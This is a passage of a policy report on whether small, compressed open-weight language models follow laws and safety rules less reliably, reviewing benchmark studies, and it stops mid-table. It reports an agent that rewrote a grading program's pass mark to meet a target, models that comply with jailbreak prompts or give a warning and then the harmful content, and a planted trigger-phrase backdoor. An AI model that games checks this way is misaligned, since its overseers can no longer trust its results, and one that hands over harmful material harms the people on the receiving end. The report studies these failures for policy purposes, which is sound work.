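# Governing small open-weight AI models when safety depends on model size

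## What is an open small model, and what could make its safety depend on size?

An open small model is a language model that anyone can download and that is compact enough to run on a phone, a laptop or the computer inside a drone. Google's *Gemma 4*, which announces a recent family of open models, describes two versions that run completely offline on phones, Raspberry Pi hobbyist computers and Nvidia's Jetson boards for robots. According to *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), running a model on the device is faster because no data has to travel to a distant server, more reliable because the model keeps working when the connection drops or an enemy jams it, and more private because the data stay on the device. It also leaves the model without supervision by the company that made it.

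### Weights and their release

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic on the words so far to predict what comes next. The numbers it uses in that arithmetic are its parameters, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Nearly all parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another, and people in the field often use the two terms interchangeably. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run, copy or alter the model.

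An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but it is not necessarily open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. The law firm Cooley warns in its guide for companies, *Unlocking the Weights*, that these licences are often written for one model and can limit commercial use or redistribution.

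Instead of releasing a model's weights, a developer can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers while users send in requests. A host can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, compress it, connect it to other software and pass it on without the developer knowing.

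In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the old version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, for which no such reversal is possible. Download sites can remove a model, which stops some casual users, but copies already on people's machines keep working. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it helps only those who choose to install it.

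### How a model becomes small enough for a phone

A developer can train a small network from scratch, but two other techniques do much of the work, often together.

Distillation trains a new, smaller "student" model, with its own weights, to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one common form, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training pushes the student towards the same probabilities. These give the student more information than the single word that came next in a document. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of examples, so if none of them involve tenancy law, for example, the student may not learn the teacher's caution about it.

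Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, without changing the number of weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. It usually uses a separate scale for each small block of weights to reduce rounding errors. One model can therefore circulate as many different files, called builds, made at different precisions and with different tools.

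The memory that the weights need follows from a short sum:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Four billion parameters at 16 bits come to 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB. At 4 bits they come to 2 GB.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

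Measurements at full precision are close to this estimate. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) recorded 7.5 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at 16 bits. At low precision, the estimate is better treated as a minimum, because many 4-bit builds keep their most sensitive weights at higher precision and the program also needs working memory. When Nema and colleagues ran two 4-billion-parameter models on an ordinary processor, neither fit in 4 GB, and both needed 8 GB, the next tier tested.

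These few gigabytes determine which models a phone can run. According to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs more memory than most flagship phones make available to apps. *MobileMoE* (2026) describes 4-bit models with 0.68 to 2.75 GB of weights running on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and an iPhone 16 Pro. Google tells developers that lower-precision versions of Gemma 4 take fewer resources to run but are generally less capable. Nema and colleagues report that models lose 1 to 2.6% of accuracy on general benchmarks at 4 bits, but this is little evidence of whether they still follow rules as well.

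This report usually draws the line for small models at 10 billion parameters, but that cutoff is a convention and does not always match what small devices can run. In July 2026, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presented a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to just over one bit per weight. It takes up 3.9 GB and fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model is mid-sized by parameter count but takes up less memory than a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision. A rule based on size therefore has to specify whether size is measured by parameter count or by memory.

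### Following a rule and refusing a request

Norm compliance is the share of cases in which a model's output follows a stated rule, which may be a law, a safety policy or an instruction from the model's operator. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 military scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, and measured compliance by dividing the number of lawful recommendations by the number of times the law of war set a limit.

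The refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, is different from norm compliance. If a model receives 100 requests to draft debt-collection letters, declines 10, writes 60 lawful letters and puts an illegal threat in the other 30, its refusal rate is 10%. Its norm compliance is 67% counting only the letters it wrote, or 70% if refusals count as compliance, so published figures are hard to compare unless the testers say how they counted refusals. A model that refused everything would never write an unlawful letter, but it would be useless. Refusing can also breach a norm, as when an operator has told the model always to give out an emergency number.

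Whether a model refuses can also depend more on the topic of a request than on the legal problems it raises. In the test by Li and colleagues, the closed models declined every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model declined a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, even though the violence and legal problems were much the same.

### Three ways size could matter

A small model may not recognise that a rule applies. People seldom mention the relevant law when they ask for something. A café owner who wants an advertisement for "a young, energetic waiter" says nothing about age discrimination, so the model has to make the connection from what it learned in training. A model with fewer parameters can store less, and may be worse at linking what it has stored to the case at hand. *WARBENCH* provides some support for this, as the models that named the applicable legal limits more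 often also respected them more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to spot the limit. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on nine models, and a general difference in ability could explain both why some models named the limits more often and why they respected them more often.

Safety training may also damage a small model's other skills more than a large model's. This training shows a finished model further examples of careful, lawful or declining answers, which changes the same weights that carry its other skills. A network with few weights may have less room to take on the new behaviour without damaging the old. Its developer would then have to choose between a safer model and a more useful one, while the developer of a large model might get both. If this hypothesis is right, ordinary benchmark scores should fall further after safety training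 in a small model than in a larger one from the same family. Tse and colleagues cite research showing interference in the other direction, in which further training on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safeguards.

The remaining explanation mostly concerns the safeguards around the model. A hosted service can screen requests, filter answers, keep logs and shut down a session that goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe these measures as a second line of defence behind the model's own training. Someone who runs a downloaded model gets none of them automatically, and Casper and colleagues note that filters supplied with the weights are trivial to disable. Cooley tells companies that they become responsible for monitoring, safeguards and security once they host a model themselves. This is also true of large open-weight models, but size matters because small models are the ones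 that fit on devices no IT department manages, and because a filter that is itself a model must share the same few gigabytes of memory.

The deployed configuration is the build together with the program that runs it, its standing prompts, its filters, the tools it can operate, the tasks it may perform and the human checks on its output. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use. The same 4-bit file might be used to suggest synonyms in a word processor or to tell a care worker how many tablets to hand out. Tse and colleagues point out that changing a model's deployment environment can alter its risk considerably while its capabilities stay the same.

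The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If small models miss rules because they know too little, a deployer can write the relevant rule into the prompt or confine the model to a narrow task, and the problem may shrink as small models improve. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had dropped roughly tenfold in a year, though he cautions that developers may tune models to such tests. If safety training is too costly at small scale, the fix has to come from developers. If the problem is missing filters, a better model would only partly help. These explanations are easy to confuse in tests. Li and colleagues, for instance, reached the large models through their developers' cloud services and ran the small ones on a laptop, so the two groups differed in more than size.

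### Good-faith failure and misuse

The café owner wanted a lawful advertisement. If the model writes one that turns away older applicants and she prints it, the result is a good-faith failure, which is harm done by a model whose user wanted it to follow the rules. If a fraudster has the same model write two hundred text messages posing as a bank, the result is misuse, which is harm done by a user who wants the rules broken. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate malfunctions from malicious use, and Tse and colleagues separate accidents from misuse.

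The café owner and the fraudster may need different rules because they respond differently to safeguards. The café owner will leave a filter switched on, read a warning, and probably accept a tool that checks advertisements against employment law. Duties to test a model for a given task, ship it with safe defaults or have a person review its output can all work for her. The fraudster will delete the filter, so the law has to rely on punishing him, on defences at the institutions he targets, such as a bank's identity checks, or on keeping capable weights out of circulation.

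Greater capability can also make a model both safer and more dangerous. A model that understands more law should make fewer honest mistakes, but the same general improvement makes it more useful to a criminal. Puri, who counts anything under 30 billion parameters as a low-compute model, estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns and found that consumer-grade hardware could run nearly all of them. His estimates assume that models of this size are good enough for the job, which he accepts is not fully proven. Some cases fall between honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. A deployer who removes a filter because it slows the app down does not want anyone to break the law, but makes it more likely that someone will.

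### Size as a measure of danger

Puri argues that most concrete AI policy manages risk by the amount of computing involved. Such laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which grows with both the parameter count and the amount of training data. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. Duties triggered by crossing such a threshold are model-level rules, which apply to the model or its developer whatever anyone later does with the model. A configuration rule would instead apply to the deployed configuration and its use.

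There is a sensible case for monitoring the largest models, since they are the most likely to have capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. But the damage a model could do is separate from how often it breaks rules in ordinary use, and as models get larger, the first may rise while the second falls. If small models comply least, a size threshold imposes duties on the models that follow rules best and exempts the ones that run where nobody is monitoring them. What, if anything, should the law require for small models, and who should have to comply?

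## Do smaller models follow rules and norms less reliably?

*WARBENCH*, the military test that Li and colleagues ran in January and February 2026, provides the clearest evidence that small models comply least. The small models complied with about a third of the legal limits that applied to them, and the best large model with more than nine in ten. Other tests show smaller gaps, no gap, or larger models doing worse. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests require models to do different things.

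### The law-of-war test

In each of the 136 scenarios, the model commands one side in a real engagement and has to draft a plan. Li and colleagues took the facts from academic conflict databases and Red Cross case records, replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with generic labels, and cut the largest wars down to single engagements. They threw out scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. Most of the remaining scenarios come from civil wars and insurgencies, where it is hard to tell fighters from civilians. Every scenario contains a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target next to a protected building, that the model has to deal with while trying to win.

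Three experts in military law turned the relevant principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist compares the military advantage a commander could expect with the likely harm to civilians, using past cases as a guide. Three language models then applied the checklists to each plan, and their majority vote determined whether the plan respected each limit.

| Model | Type | Limits respected | Limits named | Scenarios refused |
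|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | hosted | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | hosted | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | hosted | 85.0% | 82.5% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | large open | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | large open | 79.0% | 75.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | large open | 75.6% | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | small open | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | small open | 35.0% | 28.7% | 1.5% |
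| Llama-3.2-3B | small open | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

The two groups of models also made different kinds of mistakes. The hosted models mostly went wrong in difficult cases, for instance by misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, and nothing in their text suggested that they had taken the protected status of these targets into account.

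The "limits named" column gives what Li and colleagues call the constraint identification rate, the share of applicable limits that a model correctly mentioned. It helps distinguish failing to recognise a rule from recognising it and breaking it anyway. A model that knowingly broke the rules would name many limits and respect few, but each of the nine models respected slightly more limits than it named.

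The conclusion that most violations come from unrecognised rules is much better supported for small models than for large ones. Llama-3.2-3B broke 69.0% of the limits and named only 25.4%, so even if it broke every limit it named, more than 60% of its violations would involve a limit it never mentioned. The same calculation gives at least 56% for Phi-3 Mini and 51% for Qwen3.5-4B, assuming that both rates count the same list of limits. It gives no minimum for the large models, which broke so few limits that they could have first named every limit they broke.

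A model can also recognise a rule without writing it down, particularly if its plan is short or confused. When Li and colleagues had five of the models reason in writing before deciding, compliance rose by a few points, which suggests that the models had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack but had not been using it.

### How much of the gap is due to size?

The nine models differ in much more than size. They come from seven developers, and two of the small ones, Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B, date from 2024, so they were more than a year old when tested against the newest hosted models. The best-controlled comparison is between two models from the same generation of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the larger of which has about a hundred times as many parameters. The larger model complied with 79.0% of the limits and the smaller with 38.5%. Age cannot explain that difference, and it seems to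 matter little among the small models too, since Qwen3.5-4B did only 3.5 points better than Phi-3 Mini.

Even this pair does not completely isolate the effect of size. A developer may train the small and large members of a family differently, and the larger Qwen model ran on its developer's servers while the smaller one ran on a laptop. Compression does not explain the gap, because the laptop models ran at 16-bit precision in this comparison, although compressing them lowered their compliance further in a separate run. The test also included no models between 4 billion and several hundred billion parameters. Compliance might climb steadily over that range or jump somewhere within it, and lawmakers would need to know which in order to set a size threshold.

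The more serious problem is that the small models could barely do the task. Li and colleagues also scored each plan out of 10 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops. Qwen3.5-4B averaged about 2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 8. A model that cannot make a sensible plan will probably also miss the legal limits. That is a good reason to keep such models away from military planning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a 4-billion-parameter model would respect a privacy rule while sorting a clinic's email, a job it may be able to do well.

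The use of language models as judges probably does not explain the 40-point gap between the two Qwen models. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested and may have favoured their own plans. Neither Qwen model was a judge, so this bias cannot account for the gap between them. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the judges matched the human experts' verdict 85 to 93% of the time when they used the checklists, and 67 to 78% of the time when they relied on their own legal judgement. Errors on that scale could reorder models a few points apart but are unlikely to create a 40-point gap. However, the sample is small, and the agreement figures do not show whether the judges were equally accurate on the small models' muddled plans.

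The compliance figures cover only the scenarios a model answered, which could inflate the hosted models' scores because they refused more often. Even if every refusal counted as a failure, GPT-5.4 Pro would drop to roughly 72%, still almost twice the score of the best small model.

### When the user asks for something harmful

*WARBENCH* tests whether a model notices that the law conflicts with a commander's goal of winning. Most safety tests are simpler, giving the model an openly harmful request and counting how often it complies. These tests are closer to measuring misuse than good-faith failure, and model size explains less of the variation in their results.

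*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Another language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models broke at least one principle in 54.4% of cases, with a range of 6.3% to 98.1% across models.

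Larger open-weight models tend to be safer, but so do newer ones, so a simple comparison can mistake one effect for the other. Nakao and Takemoto separated the two with a regression on 45 open-weight models from four families. Among models of the same age, an increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, went with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, while a release date one standard deviation later went with a 13.0-point drop among models of the same size. Size therefore matters even after accounting for age, but a recent small model can be safer than an older large one. Several Llama models with 70 billion parameters still had high violation rates.

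Release date is probably a proxy for other factors, such as better safety training or better data. The study also cannot show whether size explains why the median violation rate was 23.7% for hosted models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, because the companies behind the hosted models do not publish their parameter counts.

Nakao and Takemoto then rewrote each order as a harmless one to check whether the safer models were simply refusing everything. They were not, but some small models did badly at both refusing harmful orders and following harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.0% of the harmless orders, more than any other model, yet like every Llama model in the study it broke the rules on more than 60% of the harmful ones. A 4-billion-parameter medical version of Google's Gemma refused 7.0% of harmless orders at first, and 96.3% after the testers added a short reminder to behave responsibly.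 This result comes from only one model, but a deployer who hopes to fix a small model by adding a sentence to the prompt should check for side effects such as refusing harmless orders.

Among models small enough to fit on a phone, the effect of size may disappear. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters, from 15 families. They used 70 harmful questions, asked both plainly and in forms meant to get round a model's safeguards. For 61.0% of the models, the average success rate across all the methods was above 40%. When asked plainly, 37.3% of the models answered over half of the questions.

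Model size had almost no correlation with the average success rate (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For some disguised requests, the larger of these small models did worse, apparently because they better understood what the user wanted. The smallest models sometimes looked safe because they lost track of the request and gave an irrelevant reply.

The share of plain requests a model answers depends heavily on its family. StableLM's chat model answered 75.7% at 1.6 billion parameters and 18.6% at 12 billion, which looks like a strong effect of size. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the rate was 35.7% at 0.6 billion, 22.9% at 4 billion and 20.0% at 14 billion, so most of the improvement came between the two smallest sizes. An older Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered 10%, a lower share than any of these.

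Training can affect the result as much as size does. The model MiniCPM comes in two 2-billion-parameter versions, one of which went through an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. That version answered 45.7% of the plain harmful questions, compared with 18.6% for the other. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the model families where they could compare the two kinds of training. The extra stage usually teaches a model to give answers people prefer, so if the pairs reward helpfulness and include few refusals, it could plausibly undo some of the caution the model learned earlier.

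### When nobody mentions the norm

The café owner in the previous section wanted an advertisement and did not mention discrimination law. Few tests cover this kind of request, in which the user means no harm and the problem is a detail. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers it for cultural norms and a few local laws in ten countries. Its everyday requests contain a mistake hidden inside a larger task, and native speakers chose the final versions. In one scenario set in Turkey, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The score is the share of relevant replies that point out the problem.

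The best hosted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected the problem 76.1% of the time. Most of the 27 models that developers had built for particular countries scored below 15%, and three with 7 to 9 billion parameters never detected it. These results resemble those of *WARBENCH*, but two very large open models did just as badly, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 11.5% and Mistral Large 3 scoring 13.8%. Qwen3.5-397B, which is also open and about as large as Llama 4 Maverick, scored 60.4%. Size may be necessary for this skill, but it is not sufficient. Llama 4 Maverick stayed within three quarters of the legal limits in *WARBENCH*, so a model that follows one kind of norm may still miss another.

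To test why models miss these problems, Choi and colleagues also gave the ten leading models short requests in which the sensitive act was the main subject, and compared the replies with those to the longer scenarios. The models identified the problem 83.2% of the time in the short requests and 49.9% in the long ones. They evidently had much of the knowledge but failed to apply it when the request was mainly about something else. This fits the pattern of unnamed limits in *WARBENCH*, and it means that a quiz on the law would overestimate how well a model obeys the law during a task. The comparison covers only the leading models, so it does not show whether small models fail for the same reason or never learned the norm.

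The same study separately tested how models respond to harmful requests. Several models had low rates of unsafe answers mainly because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent, rather than because they refused. One of them, a small French model called CroissantLLM, gave unsafe answers only 8.0% of the time but scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge test. A regulator who looked only at unsafe answers would rate such a model as one of the safest available.

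### Where larger models do worse

In some model families the trend is reversed. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated new harmful requests from a database of real AI incidents, because developers may have trained their models on the questions in older public tests. They gave these requests to 24 models, and a language model judged whether each reply was safe. Two people independently labelled 200 of the requests as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5% of them.

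Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family were generally less safe. The share of unsafe replies was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. On an older set of tests, the smallest and largest models were only about a point apart, partly because nearly every model scores well on it. Deniz and colleagues also read replies to a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful material in full.

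The small model's good result may reflect low ability, because a failed attempt at a harmful answer could count as safe. The model was not refusing everything, since it answered 96.3% of harmless questions on sensitive topics, but it got more than half of the factual questions in another part of the benchmark wrong. The hospital-robot test gives some support for the low-ability explanation. In that test, the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma model broke the rules in more than 80% of cases. The orders were short and needed only simple actions, so low ability was less likely to prevent a violation.

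The other families in *SSP-Bench* do not repeat the Gemma pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss improved slightly with size, from 2.9% unsafe replies at 20 billion parameters to 0.6% at 120 billion. Qwen3.5 hardly changed, with 1.4% at 4 billion and 1.1% at 122 billion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the worst result of all, giving unsafe replies to almost half of the requests.

Larger models can also break rules because they are better at finding ways to do so. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, in 40 scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a job, rules and a target that is hard to meet honestly. Each model runs every scenario twice, once with instructions that require it to meet the target and once with instructions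 that only make the target attractive, for a total of 80 runs. Four language models scored how serious any violation was, and their scores for their own runs were excluded.

The violation rate for gpt-oss rose from 28.8% at 20 billion parameters to 36.2% at 120 billion. For Qwen3.6, it fell from 43.8% at 27 billion to 28.8% in a much larger hosted version. In one scenario, the task was to produce a school report with a pass rate of at least 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until everyone passed. In a hospital scenario, the smaller Qwen model left out a scan for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever to keep the plan under a cost limit. The larger model ordered the scan and reported that it had missed the cost target.

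The evidence that agents can get better with size is reasonably good, but the evidence that they get worse is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model broke the rules in 10 runs where the smaller one followed them, and did better in 4. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. For Qwen3.6, the larger model did better in 13 runs and worse in 1, which would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Both probabilities assume independent runs, but each scenario appears twice, so they somewhat overstate the certainty.

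Neither comparison includes a typical phone model. The smallest models in this benchmark have 20 and 27 billion parameters, although extreme compression can now fit a model of that size onto a phone. A 4-billion-parameter agent might be too clumsy to find the pass mark in the code, or it might invent the results, but the benchmark gives no evidence for either.

### The cost of correcting a model

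All these tests take models as their developers released them. A developer can also ask how much work it would take to bring a model up to a given standard, and whether that work grows faster than the model does. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a formula for this:

B = aN^α

In the formula B = aN^α, B is the burden, meaning the computing or training data a method needs to bring a model up to a fixed safety target. N is the model's size, and a is a constant that sets the overall level. The exponent α describes how the burden grows with size. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much corrective work, so the work stays proportional to size. If α is 0.5, it needs about three times as much, so larger models need less work relative to their size. If α is above 1, they need more. Each kind of failure has its own exponent, which can also change with the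 training method.

Canale estimated exponents partly by reanalysing public data on Pythia, a family of small research models that other researchers had trained to classify text and then to resist manipulated inputs. He also ran his own corrective training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The formula gives the values in the last column.

| Failure to correct | Models | Exponent α | 95% interval | Compute for a model ten times larger |
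|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifying manipulated text | Pythia | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Choosing false answers | Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times |
| Endorsing risky goals, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 6.8 times |

Under the rule Canale set in advance, correcting the failures in the first three rows takes relatively less training as models get larger. The result for agreeing with the user is too uncertain to classify. The estimate was 0.89 before he added two more runs on the largest model. He also planted a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. A trainer who knew the phrase could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at every size. When the trainer did not know the phrase, general safety training failed at four of the five sizes,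 so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

Canale's results for the smallest models are the most relevant to phone-sized models. He counted a correction as successful only if the model lost no more than two percentage points on a general knowledge exam. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met this standard in one of its six runs on false answers and risky goals. When he repeated those two tests on the newer Qwen3 family, the smallest model never met it. This supports the previous section's suggestion that safety training does more damage to a small network's other skills. Canale also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced the general abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters and improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion. However, the failures in his own tests are concentrated in models far smaller than the 4-billion-parameter ones that people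 now run on phones.

The exponents do not measure how often a model breaks rules. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's opinion rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, yet correcting the largest did not generally take more examples. A failure can become more common with size and still be easy to fix. Users benefit only if the developer corrects the model, and a low exponent does not show that the developer has done so.

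The estimates are also fragile. The larger Qwen2.5 models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they started closer to the fixed target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09, measured in a comparable way, to 0.57. The exponents also climbed towards 1 among the larger models, so the average over the whole range makes correcting the largest models look easier than it is. The Qwen tests offered a choice of two answers, and part of the improvement could be skill at that format. None of the tests involved a law, a company policy or a real-world action, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable current models.

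### Size, family and the kind of norm

The next table compares the failure rates of smaller and larger models from the same family. Rows from different tests are not comparable because the tests differ in difficulty.

| Test and source | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a limit in the law of war (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B: 61.5% | Qwen3.5-397B: 21.0% |
| Answering a plain harmful question (Wang and colleagues) | StableLM-2 1.6B: 75.7% | StableLM-2 12B: 18.6% |
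| Unsafe reply to a new harmful request (Deniz and colleagues) | Gemma 3 1B: 6.2% | Gemma 3 27B: 14.5% |
| Unsafe reply to a new harmful request (Deniz and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B: 1.4% | Qwen3.5-122B: 1.1% |
| Leaking personal data (Deniz and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B: 93.4% | Qwen3.5-122B: 86.5% |
| Breaking rules to meet a target (Li, Fung and colleagues) | gpt-oss 20B: 28.8% | gpt-oss 120B: 36.2% |
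| Breaking rules to meet a target (Li, Fung and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B: 43.8% | Qwen3.6-Max: 28.8% |

Three results for Qwen3.5-4B show why a single safety score for a small model would be misleading. The model declined or safely handled nearly every openly harmful request, yet broke most of the legal limits in *WARBENCH*. It also had the worst privacy result of the 24 models in *SSP-Bench*, which tested them on ordinary tasks, such as summarizing or paraphrasing, using legal and medical documents that contained invented personal details. Part of that poor result comes from cases where the model repeated details in its visible reasoning but withheld them from its answer. Its much larger relative did only slightly better, and no model protected the data much more than half the time.

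These results suggest that size matters most when a model has to work out for itself that a rule applies. A request for help with fraud contains an obvious warning sign, and a developer can train even a small model to react to it. A hospital next to a target, or a custom that the user has forgotten, is a less obvious sign. The model needs the relevant knowledge and must also notice the connection while handling the rest of the task. This reading fits the large gap within the Qwen3.5 family in *WARBENCH* and the tiny one in *SSP-Bench*. It fits the privacy results less well, since the requests there carried no obvious warning and size still helped very little. Developers may not have trained their models, large or small, to treat a summary as a possible leak.

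So whether smaller models comply more or less than larger ones depends on the norm, the model family and the training, and parameter count alone predicts compliance poorly. The evidence is thinnest on good-faith failures, where policy needs it most. The only direct comparison of such failures between a phone-sized model and a large one from the same family is the Qwen3.5 pair in *WARBENCH*, on a task the small model could hardly perform. Regulators would learn more from testing models of several sizes from each family on tenancy letters, job advertisements or care instructions, using tasks that all the models can do, than from another battlefield test.

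## Does compressing a model change how well it complies?

The chat model on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy of the evaluated model, as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Compression can make the copy less compliant, but experimental results vary on how often this happens and how large the loss is. In the law-of-war test from the previous section, three small models lost about a third of their compliance at 8 bits and about two thirds at 4 bits. Kaya tested models of similar size with harmful requests and found that after 4-bit rounding, one answered more often, one less often, and one about as often as before.

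### How rounding works

Take a group of 64 weights, the smallest of which is −0.30 and the largest 0.45. The software divides the range between them into equal steps:

step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

At 4 bits there are 16 levels, separated by 15 steps of 0.05 each. A weight of 0.12 falls between the levels at 0.10 and 0.15, so the software picks the nearer one, 0.10, and stores its position on the scale, which is 8. When the model runs, the software converts the 8 back to 0.10, which is 0.02 below the original weight. At 8 bits there are 255 steps of about 0.003, and the same weight comes back as 0.1206. The largest possible error is half a step, so it is 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4.

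The file also has to record each group's scale as two 16-bit numbers, the step and the smallest value. These add half a bit per weight, so the standard "4-bit" build in Kaya's study takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

Tools differ in how they choose the levels and the rounded values. The library used in the law-of-war test spaces its 16 levels unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model and look for rounded values that change its calculations least. Many people run models on their own computers with llama.cpp, whose common Q4_K_M format uses another scheme. Models compressed with these tools may all be labeled "4-bit", but each has different rounding errors.

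### Why refusals can change when quality does not

Small errors in the weights will almost never change a model's answer to a factual question if it gives the right answer a probability of 99%, but they can easily change whether it answers a request if it is split 51 to 49 between declining and answering. A general benchmark contains many questions on which the model is confident, so the average score can stay the same while close decisions change.

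Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, provide good evidence that compression is more likely to change a model's answers when the model is uncertain about them. They gave 13 sets of questions about social bias to 50 compressed builds of ten models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Answers about which the original model was very uncertain changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time in most sets. When they trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is one cause of the changes.

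Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average score. In one set, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but the average did not change significantly. Compression may also affect social groups differently. Hua and colleagues found that bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

Rounding tools may add to the problem if they are designed to preserve general ability without specifically protecting the weights that matter for declining a request. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tried to find those weights. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects safe answers, minus a multiple of how strongly it affects ordinary text, and did the same for fairness. Keeping the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest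 to 4 reduced the damage to both safety and fairness. This fits the idea that ordinary rounding does not adequately protect such weights, though it does not show how much of the damage comes from this lack of protection.

### Large losses in the law-of-war test

The testers ran their three small models on all 136 scenarios at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The table shows the share of legal limits each model stayed within, its average plan-quality score, and how much of the 16-bit result remained at lower precision.

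| Model | Precision | Limits respected | Share kept | Plan quality (out of 10) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 16-bit | 35.0% | | 2.2 | |
| Phi-3 Mini | 8-bit | 23.5% | 67% | 1.8 | 82% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4-bit | 12.0% | 34% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16-bit | 38.5% | | 1.9 | |
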